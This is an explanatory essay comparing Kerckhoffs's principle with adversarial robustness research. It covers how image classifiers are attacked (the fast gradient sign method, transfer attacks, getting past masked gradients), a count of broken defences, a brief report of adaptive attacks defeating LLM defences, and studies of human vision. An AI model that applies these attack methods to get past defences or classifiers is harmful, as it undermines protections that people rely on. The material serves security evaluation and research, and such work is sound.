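# Kerckhoffs's principle and whether human perceptual robustness is only security through obscurity

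## What is Kerckhoffs's principle, and what does it have to do with human vision?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key, a small piece of secret information that its users can replace. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it for military ciphers in 1883, and cryptographers still follow it. Its opposite is security through obscurity, which protects a system only while attackers do not know how it works.

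Researchers in machine learning security apply the same rule to defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered, usually slightly, by searching for a change that makes a system give a wrong answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing such defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. In their view, withstanding attackers who were unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and does not show that the defence will survive the next attack.

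Yet Carlini and colleagues also call the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large". An attacker can often reduce a classifier that beats people on ordinary photographs to random guessing, far below the accuracy of even the least informed person. But no attacker has ever had complete knowledge of a human visual system, and software that had withstood only attackers without such knowledge of it would get no credit for robustness. Human vision may still be robust, but part of its apparent robustness may be security through obscurity.

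### The design and the key

Kerckhoffs taught German at a business school in Paris. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), cryptographers at the time mainly wanted a secure telegraph system. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use indefinitely. The cipher must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience, a requirement now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The cipher must also suit the telegraph, be portable and usable by one person, and require little mental effort.

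Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system (the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices needed to apply it), not to the key. He objected to relying on this secrecy because too many people must hold a copy of the material, and any engagement in which one of them takes part may expose it, even if nobody is corrupt. He would have rejected the French army's code dictionary on this ground alone. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that its military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy.

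Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers often forget the clause about changing the key. The clause about enemy hands depends on it, because something has to stay secret, and the system recovers from a leak only if its users can replace that secret. Kerckhoffs called the power to change keys essential but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. Some officers held that field orders go stale within three or four hours, so a cipher need only last that long and a change of key would take care of the rest. He answered that a besieged commander's message to a relieving army stays sensitive for longer than a day, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message under the same key.

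The American mathematician Claude Shannon reduced the rule to a short assumption in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*: "that the enemy knows the system being used". He defended it against the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. He argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system. He added that a codebreaker who is unsure which of several ciphers is in use can treat the choice among them as part of the key.

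The Caesar cipher shows the difference between a cipher's design and its key. The design is to replace each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The key is the number of places, from 0 to 25. With key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN, and with key 4 it becomes EXXEGO. If correspondents suspect that the enemy has the key, they can change it from 3 to 11 and keep the design.

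The precaution is useless for the Caesar cipher, because an enemy who knows the design can write out all 26 candidate messages and pick the one that makes sense. Any safety the cipher ever offered came from obscurity. A scrambled alphabet, in which any letter may stand for any other, has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on). Shannon calculated that a machine trying a million of them a second would need trillions of years. Codebreakers can still break it, because they can identify the letter that stands for E by how often it occurs. So a cipher needs a secret key, but having many possible keys does not guarantee that its design is secure.

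### Attacking an image classifier

GoogLeNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, each recording the brightness of one colour at one pixel, commonly on a scale from 0 to 255. It performs a series of arithmetical operations on these numbers, using constants (the parameters) set by training, and returns a score for each category. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that adding an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph could change GoogLeNet's answer. In the standard example, the network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the pattern is added.

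The perturbation budget, written ε, is a chosen limit on how much an attacker may alter a picture. A norm measures the size of the change. The usual choice for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change to any single value. A budget of 2 then lets the attacker change every value in the panda picture by up to 2 steps out of 255, all at once. The altered picture is an adversarial example if it stays within the budget and GoogLeNet gets it wrong. The budget rests on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

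The budget is one part of the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or none. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit pictures and see the system's answers.

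Full knowledge helps so much because of the gradient. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. For each value in the panda picture there is a rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. An attacker who has the parameters can compute it cheaply by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's operations from output to input. The attacker then raises every value whose rate is positive and lowers every value whose rate is negative:

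$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. Suppose three of the values are 100, 57 and 200, their rates are positive, negative and positive, and the budget ε is 2. The new values are then 102, 55 and 202. Each change has little effect alone. But GoogLeNet takes in about 150,000 values, and to a first approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of all their rates, so together the small changes raise the loss a lot.

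This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, is fairly crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change that works. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and trim the result back inside the budget.

An attacker without GoogLeNet's parameters can use a surrogate model, which is a different classifier that the attacker can inspect. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to compute the alteration, then tries the altered panda on GoogLeNet. This is called a transfer attack, and it often succeeds, even between networks with different architectures and training data. A failure is harder to interpret. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stress that success depends heavily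 on how similar the surrogate is to the target. The target may have weaknesses that the surrogate lacks.

The defender of GoogLeNet can respond with adversarial training. The defender repeatedly attacks the current version of the network, adds the altered panda images to the training set with the label "panda", and continues training. The resulting adversarially trained model is less affected by small changes to an image. Stronger attacks have broken many other defences, and NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising, though it notes that the method reduces accuracy somewhat.

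To compute a gradient by backpropagation through a person's visual system, an attacker would need a full description of it, like the one available for GoogLeNet: every connection, the strength of each, and the operation each cell performs. Nobody can get all of this from a living brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that many attack algorithms rely on access to a model's architecture and parameters, and that without similar access to the brain they do not seem applicable to people.

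An attacker who can't see inside a network can still estimate its gradient. Uesato and colleagues did this by nudging all the values of a picture up or down at random, comparing the network's scores for opposite nudges, and averaging over many such comparisons. This is harder with a person, who answers with a word or a button press instead of a finely graded score and may answer differently the next time. It could also take too many trials. NIST reports that recent query-based attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while the 38 people in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues completed between 140 and 950 trials each. One altered picture could use up most of a volunteer's participation, even without extra trials to allow for noise.

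The remaining method is transfer. Elsayed and colleagues computed alterations on a group of ten networks, showed people the altered pictures for a fraction of a second, and found that the alterations influenced their answers. This was a black-box attack on human vision that used surrogates only partly similar to it.

### Worst-case robustness and practical resistance

"GoogLeNet resists attack" can refer to worst-case robustness or to practical resistance. A network has worst-case robustness if the smallest alteration that would change its answer is large, whether or not anyone can find it. It has practical resistance if actual attackers have a hard time finding an alteration that works. Suppose a change of 1 step per value would make GoogLeNet label the panda a gibbon, but the best available attack finds nothing below 12. The network's worst-case robustness on that picture is 1, while an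 experimenter who relies on the attack will report 12.

The measured figure can only err by being too high. An attack that succeeds at 12 proves that the true figure is 12 or less, but a failed attack at 12 doesn't by itself rule out a lower figure.

Uesato and colleagues turned this gap into a quantity. Let L be the true adversarial risk, the average loss when every picture has undergone the worst alteration the budget allows. Let L̂ be the average loss under the alterations that a particular attack f finds. Then

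$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

No attack can do more damage than the worst alteration available, so L̂ never exceeds L and the obscurity is never negative. Usually nobody can compute L exactly, but a better attack gives a higher lower bound on it. One defence that tried to clean pictures before classifying them kept 75% accuracy under the earlier kind of attack, at a budget of 2. Its accuracy fell to 0% under the stronger search that Uesato and colleagues ran, so all of its apparent robustness was obscurity to the first attack.

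Shannon had made a similar distinction for ciphers. Theoretical secrecy is security against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and practical secrecy is the amount of work needed to break the cipher. About 30 letters of intercepted text are enough, in principle, to determine the solution of a scrambled-alphabet cipher in English. After that, only the labour of finding the solution protects the message. Kerckhoffs asked only for practical secrecy, since under his first requirement a cipher need not be mathematically indecipherable. His principle specifies what the attacker knows but not how much work the attacker can do, so it does not require worst-case robustness.

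A trained network with fixed parameters has no key, so it resembles a cipher with only one possible key. Such a cipher has no secrecy, as Shannon observed, because the codebreaker knows as much as the intended reader. Unlike a cipher, however, a classifier has no message to hide, so it does not need secrecy to be robust. Its worst-case robustness, unlike its practical resistance, does not depend on what an attacker knows. If no alteration within the budget changes GoogLeNet's answer, an attacker who knows every parameter will still fail.

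The claim that people see robustly is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that people resist attacks in practice, the attackers' ignorance can fairly count as part of the protection while it lasts. But it can't count towards worst-case robustness, because it affects only the measurement. The failure of every attack so far shows that no small alteration would work only if the attacks would have found such an alteration had there been one. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether this is true in any evaluation. For GoogLeNet, a white-box attacker can use the gradient to give a reasonably good, though fallible, answer. For a person, the answer depends on how closely the surrogate models resemble a brain.

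Carlini and colleagues write that an evaluation needs a sense of the maximum vulnerability, whether its purpose is security, a worst-case guarantee or comparing humans with machines. Experimenters can estimate this maximum for a machine with white-box attacks, but for people they have had to rely on attacks transferred from machines.

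## Why does machine learning security insist on attackers who know the defence?

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because claiming that a classifier is robust means claiming that no alteration within the perturbation budget changes its answer. They want researchers to test against an attacker who knows how the defence works, because that attacker has the best chance of finding such an alteration.

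They take the rule from Kerckhoffs. They think it is unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even in a threat model that hides the parameters. Suppose the owner of GoogLeNet passes every photograph through a filter that removes fine speckle. Even if the attacker has no access to the network's parameters, the test should assume that the attacker knows about the filter. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it with queries. A random number that the system draws afresh for each picture can qualify, as long as the attacker knows its distribution.

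The rule also determines who moves first. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treat an evaluation as a game and point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first. The defender can then collect samples of the altered pictures, which are all of one fixed kind, and train a network to handle them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and look for whatever it misses. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that a white-box test implies that the defender moves first. Rerunning published attacks with their default settings is close to having the attacker move first, because their inventors tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

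Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might succeed where it failed. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget fools the network. Researchers have such proofs for some networks, but each covers only the specific pictures checked. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the budgets also typically fall short of even an imperceptible change.

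To bring the upper bound close to the truth, Carlini and colleagues assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best attack. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the attacker's knowledge, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also cite Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker has ample computing power. They want an evaluation to reflect the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker. They accept a defence whose security depends on a computation beyond current technology, as that of many ciphers does, but not one whose security depends on a computation that a cluster of processors could finish in a day.

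### A classifier that hides its gradient

Gradient masking shows how misleading a failed attack can be. A defence masks its gradient if the gradient no longer gives the attacker a useful direction to follow, but the same adversarial examples still exist.

For example, suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, and answers "yes" when 3x + 4y exceeds 5 and "no" otherwise. It outputs only this label, not a score. At the point (1, 1) the sum is 7, so the answer is "yes". An attacker wants to change the answer by moving the point the shortest possible straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm).

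A gradient attack starts by measuring how fast the output changes as x and y change. Near (1, 1) the output does not change. At (0.99, 1), for example, the sum is 6.97 and the answer is still "yes". The gradient is therefore (0, 0), so an attack that follows it never moves the point from (1, 1). A tester who trusted this attack would report that the classifier withstands any budget.

Yet the boundary, the line on which 3x + 4y equals 5, is close by. Its distance from (1, 1) is

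$$\frac{3\cdot 1+4\cdot 1-5}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}=\frac{2}{5}=0.4$$

The shortest route to the line is perpendicular to it. It lowers x by 0.24 and y by 0.32, bringing the point to (0.76, 0.68). The sum there is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5, which no longer exceeds 5, so the answer becomes "no". Withholding the score made the gradient useless but did not move the boundary.

An attacker who knows the formula can restore the score, 3x + 4y − 5. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, and moving against it leads straight to (0.76, 0.68).

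An attacker who knows only that the boundary is a straight line can find the shortest distance to it from labels alone, without the gradient. Lowering x with y held at 1 changes the label at x = 1/3, after a move of 2/3, and lowering y with x held at 1 changes it at y = 1/2, after a move of 1/2. By halving the interval with each query, the attacker can locate each crossing to within about a thousandth in ten queries, or about twenty for both. The two crossings and the starting point form a right-angled triangle with sides of 2/3, 1/2 and 5/6. The shortest distance to the boundary is the triangle's height above its longest side, which is (2/3 × 1/2) ÷ 5/6 = 0.4.

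GoogLeNet has some 150,000 inputs instead of two, and its boundaries are not straight, so an attack that uses only labels needs far more queries. Even so, Carlini and colleagues report that one such method, the Boundary Attack, often finds alterations about as small as those of the best white-box attacks. They recommend trying at least one attack of this kind on every defence. An attacker who has the gradient should never do worse than one who lacks it, so if the attack without it does better, the defence is probably masking the gradient. A transfer attack is another useful check, since it does not rely on the defended network's gradient.

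### The record of broken defences

The first large survey of adaptive attacks tested detectors, which try to flag altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. One was a network for reading handwritten digits, retrained with an eleventh category for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of the alterations made by an attacker who did not know about the extra category. An attacker who knew the retrained network's parameters succeeded every time, with changes that were on average only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the unprotected network (2.26 against 2.05 in straight-line distance). Against an informed attacker, five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

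Carlini and Wagner included the uninformed attacker to show that some detectors failed even that test. According to the 2019 guide, they later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing their paper to support testing against attackers unaware of the defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that the original papers had set.

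The seven defences masked their gradients in three ways, and the attacker needed a different method for each. Some defences cleaned the picture with an operation that, like the label-only classifier, has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned picture closely resembled the original, the attacker could run the cleaning step as usual but, when computing the gradient, treat it as if it left the picture unchanged. Others altered the picture or the network at random, so the gradient differed on every run, and the attacker averaged it over many runs. Others passed the picture through so many successive computations that the gradient became almost zero or extremely large, so the attacker rewrote the problem in terms of other variables, whose gradients stayed a usable size.

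Adversarial training withstood the attacks. One adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, against attacks with a budget of 8 steps out of 255. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the defence, and their results did not contradict its inventors' claims.

Researchers responded to these results by testing more new defences with adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They then examined thirteen recent defences from top conferences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. For most, they could reduce accuracy to that of a baseline model. Some defences combined with adversarial training were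 less robust than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. So full access to a defence does not guarantee a good test, because the tester still has to find the few components that matter and choose a suitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues add that some versions of the underlying ideas might help, but that nobody had shown this with a strong enough attack.

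The way the attackers selected defences suggests that they didn't just choose easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers to propose detectors. Athalye and colleagues took every ICLR 2018 defence that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety and reported on every one they chose. By 2025 the total had passed 50 defences from leading venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

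The same paper predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test defences for large language models in this way, because the attacks cost too much. Eight months later Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve recent defences this way. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and none proved robust.

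Recent image defences have fared no better. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) re-examined a leading defence that steers altered pictures into decoy categories and then reads each decoy as the correct answer. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for such tests, again at a budget of 8. An attack that took account of the decoys reduced this to 29.52%. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% accuracy for two standard defences that clean pictures with a generative model, under an attack designed for such defences. That attack does not keep to the usual norms, however, so the result is weak evidence about small budgets. *TARO*'s own new cleaning method did better, but against an attack that predates it.

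In a neighbouring field, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same problem with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. With simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more than they had in the standard tests.

Only adversarial training and defences with a proof have survived adaptive testing with any consistency, and both have serious limits. An adversarially trained model, for example, mainly resists the kind of change it was trained on. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small changes as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

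### Do real attackers know this much?

Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this record. They count 18 broken defences themselves and call the usual robustness scores potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction". But they object that the tests have little to do with security. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make a change nobody could notice, and found no convincing example.

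The usual example is a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. A vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match do want to evade automatic detection, but they can crop the picture heavily because their viewers will put up with it.

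Attackers who can make large changes to an input may not need to know anything about the model. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended digit classifier of the time, which nobody had broken within its budget, by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. A person could still read the digits, but the classifier made an error after a median of six attempts. The attack used no information about the classifier's parameters, design or training data. A white-box test therefore covers less informed attackers only if they keep to the same budget.

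Defences can also make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model made more mistakes on ordinary pictures than an undefended one. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

They warn that assuming attackers have full knowledge can be overly pessimistic. A social media company might ban someone at the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture, which would leave that person with very few queries. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that where a deployed defence is not common knowledge, complete knowledge of it would have to come from an insider, so a fair test would include the organisation's measures against insiders. It adds that the defender can always introduce randomness that even an insider cannot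 predict.

The point about randomness is weaker than it looks, because Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences without knowing the random draws. They knew only the distribution of the draws and averaged over it. The point about insiders is stronger, because it concerns who could realistically obtain a particular system's parameters.

Evidence from industry supports the dissenters on what attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector, whose upper layers can stop most attacks and do not necessarily use machine learning. In a case study of a commercial phishing detector, attackers got through with simple tricks known for decades, and the researchers found no evidence of adversarial examples computed from gradients. Network intrusion detectors are similar, according to *A No-Defense Defense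 Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the operators do not let them query it.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that threat models should include the attacker's costs, and that a defence which works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value because those attackers are more common. They also admit that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Not finding attackers who do this shows little unless the search was good, just as a failed attack on a defence shows little unless the attack was good.

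Carlini and colleagues agree with this side that small changes under a fixed norm do not match real threats well, and that testing a particular spam detector whose attackers cannot access the model should differ from testing worst-case robustness. They also agree that if attacks are rare and their consequences mild, robustness may not justify any loss of ordinary accuracy. They defend testing against small changes because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Surviving small changes is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

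Much of the dispute concerns the difference between worst-case robustness and practical resistance. Gilmer and Apruzzese and their colleagues ask whether anyone will find a system worth the effort of breaking. That is usually the right question for the owner of a spam filter, and a white-box test is a poor way to answer it. But the answer depends on who the attackers are at the time, and attacks can become easier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave AI agents the papers and code of published image defences and asked them to write the attacks. In early 2025 the best agent succeeded against 21% of the real defences. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the need for expert labour protects systems less than it did.

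### Tests that have nothing to do with security

Some researchers measure robustness without having any attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A determined adversary might find the failure by searching for it. The adversary is used here only to measure robustness, so it does not matter whether such a person exists or how much effort the search would take.

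The same is true when researchers use robustness to compare machines with people. The objections about bans, insiders and the price of an attack all concern deployed systems, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly leave aside work on small perturbations that has other motives, such as imitating biology. A claim that people are more robust than a network compares the smallest alterations that would change each one's answers. If researchers search for these alterations thoroughly on the network but not on people, part of the difference they measure comes from the unequal searches.

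Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to assume an infinitely thorough adversary whatever the purpose of the test, including when they study the gap between humans and machines.

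## On what evidence are people said to see robustly?

Carlini and colleagues do not hold the human side of this comparison to the same standard. They think the "astonishingly large" gap suggests a fundamental difference in how people and machines make decisions, but all their evidence for it comes from attacks on machines. They cite no experiment in which anyone searched as hard for pictures that fool people and failed to find them. The only study of people they mention here is an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, cited in a footnote, and it counts against the claim. In their summary, time-limited humans "appear vulnerable to some forms of adversarial examples". Evidence for human robustness therefore has to come from other work.

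### The crocodile conjecture

The most exact version of the claim comes from two vision researchers. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that people do not suffer from adversarial examples at all. They complain that researchers have used the word "adversarial" for many kinds of picture that people get wrong, and they want it to mean the same for people as for networks. Write i for a picture, l for its correct label and f for the person or network that classifies it. The altered picture i + δ is a targeted adversarial example if

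$$f(i)=l,\qquad f(i+\delta)=t,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

where t is a wrong answer that the attacker picked beforehand and p indicates the norm. In an untargeted attack, any answer other than l will do. Pictures that are merely hard or ambiguous do not qualify, and neither do the known visual illusions, because what makes adversarial examples a problem for networks is that an attacker can start from any picture.

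Their test case is a photograph of bananas that an attacker tries to pass off as a crocodile. If large enough changes were allowed, the attacker could replace the bananas with a crocodile, so they set the limit, ε, to 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value in the picture may change by at most 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, so a value of 200 must stay between 198 and 202. Within this limit, they made a standard network, ResNet-50, label the bananas a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They believe that no change within the limit would make a person answer "crocodile", and they call this the crocodile conjecture.

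The conjecture is narrower than the claim that people see robustly. If an alteration within the limit made people mistake the bananas for yellow peppers, it would be a successful untargeted attack under the definition above, but the conjecture, read literally, would still be true.

They argue that people rely heavily on shape to recognise objects, and that a tiny alteration cannot change an object's shape very much. The evidence that people rely on shape is good. In one experiment, people looked for 200 milliseconds at pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They nearly always answered according to the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more often classified the pictures by texture, with a bias of between 57.1% and 82.8% depending on the network.

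This is the best argument for human robustness in the literature discussed here, because it does not depend on any attack having failed. If it is sound, it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the brain. But it infers what people would do in the worst case from what they usually do, and that step is doubtful. The pictures in the experiment had not been optimised against people, so the results do not show that the visual system reads shape correctly in every picture within the budget. Anything that detects an outline has to combine the brightness of many points, and the panda attack works because many small changes can add up. Wichmann and Geirhos report that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than earlier networks, and that fooling them takes a larger alteration. Both findings fit the argument, but attackers can still fool these networks.

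Wichmann and Geirhos say they would "love to be proven wrong" and describe a test that would convince them. Viewers would look directly at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and the alteration would have to stay within the 1% limit. The experiment in Carlini's footnote does not meet these conditions. Its viewers saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, chose between related categories such as dog and cat, and were right only about 75% of the time to begin with.

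Wichmann and Geirhos also admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether adversarial examples for people exist. The usual methods of finding them do not work on human perception, which is noisy, depends on what the person has just seen, and provides no gradient. The standard tools therefore cannot attempt the test they propose. Elsewhere in the same review, they warn that failing to train one network to do a task shows only that this network failed with this training. The same caution applies to a failed attack on people. Yet they also argue that people and deep neural networks (DNNs) must process pictures differently "precisely because only DNNs are known to be vulnerable", even though what anyone knows about a system's vulnerability depends on how well they could attack it.

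Nobody appears to have published this exact test. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues came closest in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), where they changed values by up to 2 steps out of 255, which is inside the limit. They asked people which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like, say, a cat, and the choices followed the alteration 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When people classified a single altered picture, they made few errors even with changes of up to 16 steps, about six times the limit. This second result favours the conjecture, although the attackers had computed the alterations on networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed people's answers far more often, but their alterations were up to nearly eight times as large, in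 straight-line distance, as the crocodile limit allows.

### Pictures that defeat networks

Some of the evidence for human robustness involves no attacker. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment in which people and three networks sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories. At a level of noise that reduced the networks to guessing (6.25% correct), people got 50–60% right. This lead has shrunk. In a 2021 comparison of 52 networks across many kinds of distortion, those trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to people, and two did better than people overall, though people remained well ahead on blurred pictures. Random tests like these can easily miss rare failures.

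Other researchers did search for failures, but only in networks. One group looked for camera angles from which networks misclassify everyday objects. The networks were typically 70–80% accurate on ordinary photographs, but most fell below 20% at slightly unusual angles. Wichmann and Geirhos add that people recognise these objects quickly and effortlessly, at least in the published examples. Nobody looked for angles from which people struggle to recognise objects that networks classify correctly.

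Wichmann and Geirhos describe how much the choice of test pictures matters. They imagine a set of adversarial examples and objects seen from odd angles, on which networks could score 0% while people would hardly suffer. They also imagine a set of ordinary distorted pictures, selected so that people do badly and networks do very well. Together, the two sets would show that people and networks see differently, but not which is more robust, because each would do badly on the pictures selected against it.

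Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, altered 48 pictures until VGG19, another standard network, labelled every one a gibbon. Fourteen people then viewed the pictures in a brain scanner for 300 milliseconds each and pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same broad category as the one before, either animate (a human or animal face) or inanimate. Their accuracy was 97.5% on the original pictures, and 97.7% and 96.6% on pictures altered by two white-box attacks. The differences were not statistically significant.

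The attacks were white-box only for VGG19. The people in the scanner faced transfer attacks from a single surrogate, which are a weak test even between two networks. The task was also coarse, since someone who mistook a dog's face for a gibbon would still have pressed the right button. In the scans, patterns of activity in early visual areas differed between adversarial alterations and random noise, which suggests that the alterations were not simply invisible. Han and colleagues speculate that some later stage of human vision corrects for the alteration. If such a stage exists, an informed attacker would design attacks against it, much as Carlini and Wagner did against detectors that had caught uninformed attackers.

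### Guessing what the machine saw

Another line of research is about whether these pictures mean anything to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, collected pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks. In eight experiments, most with 200 people, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to the pictures and asked them to guess those answers.

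Zhou and Firestone first used 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the set, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. In a harder version, they chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of people still tended to favour the first. With all 48 labels on the screen at once, 88% of people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the instructions did not mention a machine and just asked "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone found similar results with altered handwritten digits (89%), photographs with a small adversarial patch in one corner (87%) and computer-generated objects with adversarial textures (83%).

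Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures. This makes the gap between human and machine vision look less strange, since people can apparently see some of what misleads the network. But a person who correctly guesses that the machine answered "bagel" has not been fooled. In a draft of the paper, Zhou and Firestone (2018) compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A network cannot make that distinction, because it has to pick one of its labels.

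Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. In the experiments with 48 labels, someone who guessed at random would match the machine on one picture out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, together with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would do. The probability of exactly k matches is

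$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the first figure to the second gives 45%, the share of blindfolded participants who would count as agreeing with the machine.

Dujmović and colleagues preferred to report the average share of pictures on which people matched the machine. With 48 labels, this was about 10%, against 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on even half of the pictures. For the altered digits it was 16%, against 11%. The experiments with two labels showed stronger agreement, at 74% for the abstract patterns and 73% for the corner patches, against 50%. They accept that the original method was a reasonable way to test whether there was any agreement, but object that it gives little information about how much.

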